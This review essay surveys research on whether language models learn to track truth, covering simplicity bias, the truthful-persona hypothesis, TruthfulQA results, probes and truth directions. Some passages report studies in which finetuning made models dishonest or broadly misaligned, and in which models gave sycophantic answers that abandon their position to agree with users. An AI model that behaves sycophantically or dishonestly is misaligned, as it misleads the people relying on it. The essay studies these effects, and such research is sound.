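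In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training preserves this bias or adds its own. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a different random start, until every network classified all its training examples correctly. They measured how often the trained networks gave each set of labels to the test examples, and estimated how often random parameters that fitted the training data would give the same labels. The two probabilities were close for several kinds of network, on tasks that included handwritten digits and film reviews. Changing the batch size or training algorithm made only small differences.

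On this evidence, the preference for simplicity comes mainly from how networks turn parameters into functions, and gradient descent preserves it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) likewise attributes simplicity bias to the whole set-up, including how the network is initialized. But training may add more to this bias than the early experiments suggest. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which gradient descent on small batches shrank the weights on irrelevant inputs, whereas gradient descent on the full data did so only with an explicit penalty. These experiments also differ from pretraining, because Mingard's networks could fit every label, whereas no language model can reach zero loss on documents that continue the same words in contradictory ways.

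In a later experiment, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*) varied the strength of the preference for simple functions. They used a type of network in which a wider spread of starting parameters weakens this preference, and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a weaker preference did much worse when the target function was simple, and a learner with no preference did no better than guessing. Networks with weaker and stronger preferences both did badly on very complex targets.

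Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the wide-spread network, with its weaker bias, gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless a learner's bias offsets that growth, the complicated functions together outweigh the simple ones.

The strength of the bias depends on engineering choices. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) singles out the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. People choose activation functions that make networks train well, and a different choice would change which of two rival accounts counts as simpler.

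### Simple patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels on 20% to 80% of the training images. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they memorised the random labels.

Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by counting the images for which a tiny change to the pixels could flip the network's answer. A high count means that the boundaries between classes wind closely around the data. The count rose steeply as the networks went from learning the real pattern to memorising the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels but had little effect on learning from real ones.

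Accuracy counts only the top answer, though, so a network that matched the label frequencies would also score well, as in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels. Arpit's experiment is good evidence about the order of learning, but it doesn't show whether the network ever gave the right label a higher probability than its frequency in the training data.

Language models also start with simple patterns. *Position* (2026), a call to study how models change during training, collects several such findings. Very early in training, a language model's predictions follow how common each word is overall. A small part of the network that predicts each word from the one before it also forms early. Refinetti and colleagues found that image networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complex relations.

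But simple patterns also tend to be frequent. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favour only what occurs often in the training data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes simple patterns common. If so, much of the apparent bias towards simplicity is a bias towards frequency, and a simple truth that few documents state would gain no advantage from being simple.

Experiments with artificial functions can separate the two explanations, because the experimenter controls the frequencies. In such tests, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, seem strongly biased towards simple functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) surveys evidence that this bias is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. In particular, transformers favour functions with low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes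 when one input does. Parity, the function that checks whether the number of ones in a list is odd, has the highest possible sensitivity, since changing any digit changes the answer. The bias may be stronger in larger models. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that larger forecasting models have an extra simplicity bias that helps to prevent overfitting.

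Simplicity bias can stop a transformer from finding the right answer. In one set of experiments in *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers trained on corrupted inputs failed to learn the function that produced the labels, and they still failed when tested on clean inputs. Adding an explicit penalty for complexity made almost no difference. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), transformers' simplicity bias is so extreme that researchers can construct datasets on which they fail in this way.

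Noise reduces the accuracy of complicated rules more than simple ones, even if training has no bias toward simplicity. Suppose each input has a 10% chance of being recorded wrongly. A rule that copies one input is still right 90% of the time. A rule that takes the parity of five inputs is right only when an even number of them are wrong, which happens 66% of the time ((1 + 0.8⁵)/2). Likewise, a true account that depends on many details will predict a careless text less well than one that depends on a single detail.

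### When the simple answer is wrong

A network can also rely on a simple cue when the data contain a better one. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with artificial data, as *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. Each example had two coordinates, and either was enough to tell the two classes apart. A single cut separated the classes on the first coordinate. The second required two cuts, because one class filled a middle band with the other class on both sides. Networks relied on the first coordinate even when it left a narrower gap between the classes, which made their answers less robust. According to *Sometimes less is more*, this kind of bias is hard to correct with common remedies such as adversarial training.

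A model may be able to predict a passage from many cues of this kind, such as a memorised phrase, a stock sentence pattern, the style or the topic. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that the loss drops as soon as a model learns one of these cues, even if it has learned nothing deeper, which leaves less error to drive further learning. The paper's remedy is to give the model more copies or paraphrases of the passages that are difficult for it.

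Many true explanations are more complicated than the myths about the same subject. Summer is warm because the tilt of the Earth's axis makes sunlight more direct and days longer, but many people think it is because the Earth is closer to the Sun. A learner with a strong simplicity bias might well settle on the simpler, mistaken explanation. In the 2023 experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the networks with the stronger bias usually learned a function simpler than the target.

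More training data can reverse a preference for simple shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the full account takes 200 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per question. The shortcut and its corrections are shorter in total for up to 383 questions, and beyond that the full account is shorter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts this kind of shift from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training data grow.

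Which account is simpler also depends on what the model has already learned. A model that has learned about orbits and angles needs few extra bits to encode the tilt of the Earth's axis. Zenil and colleagues note that the choice of universal machine can substantially change the measured complexity of short objects, and a single factual claim is very short.

The switch to the full account depends on the shortcut making mistakes that raise the training loss. The data in the example above were correct answers, but a language model trains on sentences that people wrote, and someone who believes the myth about summer will write sentences that the myth predicts perfectly. More documents of that kind reinforce the myth. Reports of hot Januaries in Australia contradict it, but they raise its loss only if the model uses the same explanation of the seasons to predict both kinds of text.

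## Do models sort their sources into truthful and untruthful speakers?

An astronomer may explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, while another writer thinks summer comes from being closer to the Sun. The two usually also use different words, mention different things and make different claims elsewhere in the same text. A model that picks up these differences can predict both writers well, because it doesn't have to settle on one account of the seasons. It may also learn which writers tend to be right.

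### Language models as models of speakers

Andreas argues that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough picture of the beliefs, goals and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that this picture affects what the model writes. He tested the idea on the encyclopaedia whose authors believe set A, set B or everything in both. He generated 10,000 unsigned articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them.

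Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted an author who believes only A, 33% fitted one who believes only B, and 36% mixed the two. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. That is about as accurate as possible, because an author who believes everything will sometimes write five statements in a row from a single set by chance. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state over A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

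Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. The value of a single unit in the network distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled which kind the network wrote.

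Neither network favoured any of its speakers. The encyclopaedia network wrote like an A-believer about a third of the time because A-believers had written about a third of the articles.

### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues extend this idea from single speakers to groups. In their account, personas generate speakers, who generate text. The BBC, for example, is a speaker with certain beliefs and a formal style. A persona determines which beliefs and styles are likely to occur together. Joshi and colleagues count text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept, and as untruthful if it is plausible but wrong. They consider only falsehoods that the training data support, not ones that a model makes up.

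No source is right about everything, so a model can't learn a general notion of truth by copying the best one. It has to connect sources that are reliable on different subjects, and it can do so only through features their texts share, such as formality or agreement on certain facts.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first, about models, is that a language model infers from the context whether it is dealing with a truthful or an untruthful group of speakers, represents this in its activations and continues the text to match. The second, about data, is that a model can do this only if the truthful speakers in its training data have features in common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the reason to expect next-token training to produce such inferences about speakers: traits, values and style persist across a speaker's documents, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier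 to predict.

### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

Joshi and colleagues tested the part about models on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a well-known set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover subjects from health and law to superstition. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote them to provoke imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely given the training text. These falsehoods are coherent, and many people repeat them.

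The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the true but uninformative answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

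Frequency matching would explain this, since a larger model fits its training text more closely, including its superstitions. But Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the remaining ones might just have been confusingly worded. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on these versions.

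The trend has since reversed. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) still listed TruthfulQA as a case of unwanted imitation, but Joshi and colleagues already described the trend as U-shaped, citing *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). That paper found that on six of eleven other tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered in the largest model. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), from the TruthfulQA team, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest. Scores seemed to rise with size even among base models, which have had only pretraining. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so later training accounts for much of the improvement. The team was unsure how far the reversal holds when base models write their own answers instead of choosing between given ones.

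The reversal is evidence against the simplest frequency account, according to which models that fit human text more closely should always make more human errors. Larger models might be better at recognising when a context calls for an informed speaker, as the persona hypothesis would suggest. But newer models are also trained on different data, which may contain more accurate answers to these questions.

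Andreas treats TruthfulQA as evidence that the implied speaker matters. GPT-3 was truthful about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% with one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. However, TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful. Lin and colleagues found that only 21% of the answers under the best prompt were both true and informative, and that changing the prompt did not significantly change that figure. The professor prompt seems to have made GPT-3 more cautious without increasing how often it gave correct answers.

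### Predicting a false answer from the question

If a model infers a speaker from the question, its activations should indicate whether its answer will be truthful before it starts answering. Joshi and colleagues tested this in Alpaca, an open instruction-tuned model. They recorded its activations on each TruthfulQA question before it answered. GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had trained to assess truthfulness, then labelled each answer as truthful or not. Joshi and colleagues trained a probe on half of the questions to predict these labels from the question activations alone, and tested it on the other half.

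The best probe had an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right). Probes did no better than guessing on the fixed instruction before each question, and they improved as the model read more of the question. Giving the probe the answer as well helped only a little.

The probes' accuracy was about 70%. Alpaca gave untruthful answers to about 61% of a test sample, so predicting "untruthful" every time would be right about 61% of the time. The questions therefore carry a modest signal.

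The signal may come from the question rather than from a speaker. Joshi and colleagues think it probably reflects the question's style or a false assumption in it. "Who really caused 9/11?", for instance, sounds like a question a conspiracy theorist would ask. To check whether the probe was merely recognising topics on which Alpaca does badly, they tested it within each of the six largest categories, and it beat guessing in five.

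That check doesn't rule out a third possibility, that the probe detects how confident the model is. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on general trivia, where a wrong answer more often comes from ignorance than from a popular myth. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted from the question whether the answer would be correct. They also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not on mathematical word problems. The probes' scores correlated strongly with whether a model answered "I don't know", which suggests the probes measured confidence.

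A confidence signal could produce much of what Joshi and colleagues found. To separate this explanation from theirs, someone would have to show that the probe still predicts false answers on questions the model answers correctly in another context.

### Training on unrelated answers

Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The questions have little factual connection to one another, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer whether one cold day disproves global warming. They trained a second copy on false answers, and two more on ordinary questions from the TriviaQA and MS MARCO datasets.

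| Further training | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human graders | BIG-bench misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training on true answers nearly doubled Alpaca's score, as measured by GPT-judge, and training on false answers cut it to about a quarter. Neither control improved the score, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain. The gain persisted when Joshi and colleagues left whole categories out of the training data, and a quarter of the training questions were enough to produce it. They conclude that the training taught Alpaca few facts and mostly made it answer as a truthful speaker, whatever the question suggested.

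The gain was smaller when people graded the answers (26 points instead of 35). Lin and colleagues trained GPT-judge partly on TruthfulQA's own reference answers, so it may score a model too highly if the model has learned to write like them. The drop after training on TriviaQA also suggests that the format of the answers affects the score. Trivia answers are short and definite, and a model that imitates them loses the credit TruthfulQA gives for hedging.

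The last column of the table shows scores on 83 questions about other misconceptions. Truthful training raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, but each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points, so this is not evidence of an improvement. The fall to 30.7% after untruthful training is too large for the margins to explain, so only the effect of untruthful training clearly carried over to this second benchmark. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes a related effect, in which finetuning open models on misaligned examples made them dishonest on separate tests of honesty.

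Much of the gain on TruthfulQA could come from learning how its true answers sound. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested how well such cues distinguish true answers from false ones in the 2025 version of the benchmark. Their classifier received only six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations and hedges, and never saw the question. It was right 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also cite work by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model reached 83% from the answer options alone.

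The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. It also describes a test that reverses the stylistic cues, so that the false answer contains a hedge or a denial and the true one is a plain assertion. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 27% of this test right. Training on a cleaned version of the benchmark raised that to 45%. At least some models trained on TruthfulQA therefore learn to recognise the style of its true answers instead of their truth.

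*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found a similar dependence on wording. Zolfaghari finetuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers from TruthfulQA and one on incorrect ones. Probes could tell the activations of the two copies apart almost perfectly, and in four of the models they could also do so on exam questions from another dataset. But their accuracy fell to near chance on paraphrases of the original questions.

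A debunker is a recognisable kind of speaker, so a model that learned to sound like one would still loosely fit the persona hypothesis. But it would answer wrongly whenever the correct answer is a surprising "yes".

### An arithmetic world

To test the part of the hypothesis about data with speakers they could control, Joshi and colleagues generated equations such as "A | 31 op 42 = 11", where the letter stands for the speaker. Each operator has two readings, which they called true and false. For one operator, the true reading adds the first digit of x + 4 to the first digit of 2y, and the false reading adds the last digit of 2y to the first two digits of x. For 31 and 42, the true answer is 11 and the false one is 35. A speaker who is truthful on an operator uses its true reading at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one uses it at most 20% of the time.

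They trained small transformers on two such worlds, each with seven speakers and four operators. Speakers D to G never used the fourth operator in training.

| Speaker | World with a truthful persona | World without one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Truthful on all four operators | Each truthful on two of the four |
| C | Untruthful on all four | Truthful on two of the four |
| D | Untruthful on operators 1 to 3 | The same |
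| E and F | Truthful on some of operators 1 to 3 | The same |
| G | Truthful on operators 1 to 3 | The same |
| **Model's answers for G on operator 4** | **True reading** | **False reading** |
| **Model's answers for D on operator 4** | **False reading** | **No clear pattern** |

The model extended each speaker's record on the first three operators to the fourth. G never used the fourth operator in training, so the data don't determine how often G would give its true reading. A model that ignored the speakers would treat D and G alike. In the world with a persona, it would give the true reading about 63% of the time for both, the average of roughly 90% for A, 90% for B and 10% for C.

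In the world without a persona, G's closest match was a speaker who had been truthful on two of the same operators but untruthful on the fourth. The model followed that speaker and gave false answers for G on the fourth operator, even though all of G's training data was truthful.

Truth plays no part in this result. Joshi and colleagues picked at random which reading of an operator to call true, so A and B have only their agreement in common. The model extended D's untruthfulness to the new operator just as it extended G's truthfulness. A group of speakers who shared one consistent set of false beliefs should form an equally good persona. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can sort speakers by whom they agree with, which separates truth from falsehood only if truthful speakers form a group of their own.

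### Two answers and a choice between them

Joshi and colleagues also trained one probe to read the true answer from the network's activations at the equals sign, just before it answers, and another to read the false one. For the truthful speaker G, the probes found the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79%. For the untruthful speaker D, the figures were 93% and 96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operator reached only 45–48% and 24–25%. The network apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the speaker. If large models do the same, finetuning only has to change which answer they output, which would explain why Alpaca needed so few examples.

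Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide some evidence from much larger models. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play fifteen historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they collected false claims the character would have accepted (for example, that a luminiferous aether carries light) and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe scored how true each claim looked in the model's activations, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

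Finetuning Llama on 300 answers in character made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time. But the scores of false claims the character believed rose by only 0.05, and the model defended those claims 14% of the time when challenged. Its activations nevertheless separated claims the character would accept from claims he would reject. So the model carried information about both what is true and what the character would believe, and playing the role changed its output far more than its representation of truth.

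Training can also change that representation. Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The finetuning raised their probes' scores for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. They caution that the probes might measure how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model treats it as true.

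### Speakers without labels

In the arithmetic world, a letter identifies the speaker of every equation. Most web text has no such label for reliability, and Joshi and colleagues list this among the limits of their experiment. (They also suggest that a few labels might go a long way, since fact-checking sites mark some statements as true or false.)

Current models can clearly identify speakers from text alone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. None of the reviews had ever been public, but the model named the reviewer for 55% of them without a list of candidates. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

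Recognising a writer depends on having seen a lot of their work. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, could not name who wrote any of 91 stories by writers it didn't know. A truthful persona would be most useful with unfamiliar writers like these, because the model has to judge what kind of speaker they are instead of recognising them individually.

Another limit is that Alpaca was instruction-tuned, so its truthful persona, if it has one, may not come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits, extracted from a model early in pretraining, could still steer the model after later training. This suggests that pretraining creates personas and later training adjusts them, though it doesn't show that a truthful persona is one of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that later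 training can also change how a model represents truth.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* by testing models that had only been pretrained. They used versions of OLMo3, an open model, saved at many points during pretraining. In one test, the prompt contained 90 unremarkable facts about Hitler, such as the name of his dog, written as questions and answers. From 2 trillion tokens of training onwards, the 32-billion-parameter model named him about 90% of the time. But on questions that required it to use that identity, such as naming his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next.

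They also tested whether models follow truth or plausibility. The prompt gave obvious statements with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). The model then had to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Someone who had labelled everything correctly so far should get these right too. Throughout pretraining, the models switched abruptly between labelling statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

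Finetuning results were just as unstable. Training on insecure code made some of the saved versions more misaligned and others slightly safer. The results for Alpaca come from a single model, and might have been different if its pretraining had stopped a little earlier or later.

Recent papers, including *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), build on the hypothesis. Its claim that models infer speakers is well supported, but there is much less evidence that they sort speakers by truthfulness rather than by confidence, tone or plausibility.

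### Choosing a speaker and learning from one

These experiments concern which speaker a model imitates when it answers. A model could choose speakers perfectly and still learn equally from all of them. Suppose one archive record dates a tunnel to 1951, one message-board post dates it to 1948, and no other document mentions it. A model that has learned both claims can give 1951 in the style of an archive and 1948 in the style of a message board. If nothing in the question indicates a speaker, the model has to divide its probability between the two years according to how often each kind of speaker writes in that context. The archive persona makes 1951 easier to elicit, but it hasn't made the model learn more from the archive record during training.

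An experiment showing that models learn truthful text more readily would have to present conflicting claims equally often from both kinds of source, then test the model without any cue to the speaker. Joshi and colleagues did not design their arithmetic world for this. They made the true and false readings about equally complex so that the network would learn them at similar times. They leave open whether truthful answers are simpler to model in real text, and simplicity bias could favour either side.

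Choosing a speaker also cannot give the model a fact that is missing from its training data. The model could answer truthfully for G on the fourth operator only because A and B had used that operator's true reading. If every document about the tunnel gives the wrong year, a model that infers a careful and well-informed speaker will still repeat it.

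## Why would tracking truth help a model predict text?

A writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to say that the Earth is flat. A model that could recognise the first claim as false could predict the second better, even if the writer's style gave no clue. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, a pattern that Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call truth co-occurrence in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Their hypothesis is closely related to the truthful persona, but it does not require truthful speakers to share a vocabulary or tone. It also makes the benefit of tracking truth easy to calculate.

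### What one bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues imagine passages that each make two claims, such as "The capital city of France is Paris" and "Churchill's nationality is British". A single hidden bit determines how both answers are chosen. With probability ρ, both are right. Otherwise, each is a random pick from A possible answers.

Suppose a model has memorised the right answers and has to predict the second answer in a passage. If it ignores the first claim, the best it can do is match the overall frequencies, giving the right answer a probability of about ρ and each wrong answer (1 − ρ)/A. Its loss is −log₂ ρ in a true passage and log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) in a false one.

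A model that can infer the hidden bit does better. In a true passage its loss is zero. In a false passage it still has to guess among A random answers, so its loss is log₂ A. The bit therefore saves −log₂ ρ in a true passage and −log₂(1 − ρ) in a false one. Weighting each saving by how often it occurs gives

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ.

| Share of true passages (ρ) | Bits saved in a true passage | Bits saved in a false passage | Average saving, H₂(ρ) |
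|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.081 |

The formula is exact only when A is very large, because a random answer is occasionally right. With 512 possible answers and ρ = 0.99, the average saving is 0.080 bits, while the formula gives 0.081.

When most passages are true, most of the reduction in loss comes from the false ones (82% of it at ρ = 0.99), where the model gives the right answer less probability. Averaged over all passages, the right answer still gets about 99% probability, the same as without the bit. Tracking truth in this way is frequency matching that makes better use of the context.

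H₂(ρ) is also an upper limit, reached only if the first claim reveals the bit. In this artificial world the first claim almost always does, because a random answer has only a 1/A chance of being right. Real writers mix truth and error, so one claim reveals much less about the next.

### How strongly do falsehoods cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in real text, using a collection of articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. They kept the 71,274 event mentions, from 2,913 articles, that the annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. Of these, 2.09% were false. The chance that two mentions from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if falsehoods were scattered at random. Rates of falsehood also varied between articles 23% more than expected by chance.

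If one event in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2.1% to 4.3%. If the first label always determined the second, knowing the first would save a model H₂(0.0209), or 0.146 bits, when predicting the second. With the clustering that Ravfogel and colleagues measured, the same calculation gives a saving of only about 0.0003 bits, some 500 times less. The average article has 24 events, so clues from several could add up. A single truth signal could also serve every topic, so it would take little capacity to store. But clustering this weak creates little training pressure to learn such a signal.

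A more basic problem is that the labels don't record whether the writer was right. They come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone. "Certainly false" means that, according to the text, the event did not happen. The event in "The storm never reached the coast" would get that label, although the sentence may well be true. The false claim "NASA staged the moon landing" would count as reporting an event that certainly happened.

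In these articles, then, mentions of things that didn't happen cluster together. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the articles as news, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built the underlying collection, *MAVEN*, from Wikipedia, where outright falsehoods are probably less common than on much of the web. The hypothesis may still be right, and the persistence of speakers' beliefs is a good reason to think it is. Testing it would require a large body of fact-checked text.

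### How one layer can detect a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues next asked how a network could work out the hidden bit. They used a transformer with a single layer and gave every subject and answer its own direction in the network's activations. Write e for a token's direction as input, u for its direction as a possible output, g(x) for the right answer to subject x, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject whose right answer is y. After training, the layer's main matrix, W, does roughly this to a subject and an answer:

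W e(x) = −α e(x) + β u(g(x))

W e(y) = α e(g⁻¹(y)) − β u(y)

Here α and β are positive numbers whose values can differ somewhat between the two lines. The first line contains the stored association from France to Paris. The second line contains the reverse association, from Paris to France, and subtracts Paris as an output.

The network adds the two results. If the passage pairs France with Paris, the France terms cancel and so do the Paris terms. If it pairs France with Rome, nothing cancels, and the sum keeps terms for France, Italy, Paris and Rome. A false claim therefore produces a longer vector than a true one.

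The next step, normalisation, divides the vector by its length. Suppose the signal for "British" has strength 3 and the rest of the vector has length 4. The total length is 5, so the normalised signal is 0.6. If a mismatch adds leftovers of length 12 at right angles to the rest, the total length is 13 and the signal falls to 0.23. A stronger signal produces larger scores and therefore more confident probabilities, so the network relies more on its memory after a true claim than after a false one. In the idealised version of the circuit, a false first claim leaves "Paris" tied with "British" as the answer to the question about Churchill.

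Normalisation also lets a linear probe read the bit. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the position of the first answer, no linear probe can separate true passages from false ones in this network before normalisation, but one can afterwards. This gives the network a truth direction, which is a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones, even though nobody labelled any passage as true or false during training.

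### Memorising first, checking later

In a fuller version of the experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the network, including the attention that controls which earlier tokens it uses. The data had 512 subjects and 512 answers, and 99% of the passages were true. The network memorised the answers within about 1,000 batches, and it then gave the right second answer a probability close to 1 even in false passages. A probe began to separate true passages from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million passages. Around the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the right answer after a false claim.

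The order of the two phases makes sense because the network can't compare a claim with an answer it hasn't stored yet. A higher share of true passages delayed the second phase, but it still occurred when 99.9% were true. When every passage was true, the network never developed the truth signal and learned to attend only to the current subject, because earlier claims gave it no useful information. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple English sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

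Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model whose developers released versions saved throughout pretraining. They gave each version a factual statement to complete, preceded by statements that were either all true or all false.

| Training step | Top choice is the right word | Extra entropy after false statements | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
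| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The entropy column shows how much less certain the model was after false statements than after true ones. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

In Pythia the phases overlap. The truth signal grows while the model is still memorising, perhaps because training a real model keeps introducing new facts. The gap in certainty, however, keeps widening after memorisation has slowed. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in this model. The signal builds up gradually over many layers, so the one-layer circuit shows one way to track truth, but large models may do it differently.

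Llama 3 8B was also tested on statements about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones made the right answer more probable, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis. But language models pick up all sorts of patterns from their prompts, so the drop doesn't show that falsehoods clustered in Llama's training data.

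### Where truth directions fail

Other researchers had found truth directions in large models before Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an explanation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Burns and colleagues found one without using labels, and that Marks and Tegmark found directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an earlier set of truth classifiers failed on negated statements.

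Poulis and colleagues traced this failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the first kind, but in layers 4 to 10 they got the second kind almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near zero. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

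A probe that detected only whether two names belong together would wrongly classify "Paris is not in Australia" as false, because the names don't match. Ravfogel's circuit would presumably make the same mistake, since it compares a subject with an answer and can't handle "not". The middle layers of a large model evidently do more than match names.

Models don't represent truth in the same way for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. The four models in these tests had between 2 and 9 billion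 parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Truth directions also depend on why a statement is false. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. The probes almost completely failed on sycophantic answers, in which a model abandons its original position to agree with the user. They also failed when the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all these cases did well on each, which suggests that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones.

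The model may not use the general direction, though. When Ying and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B along it, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas pushing along most of the narrower directions raised it slightly. Ravfogel and colleagues had more success with their intervention, but they took their direction from the same collection of facts they tested it on.

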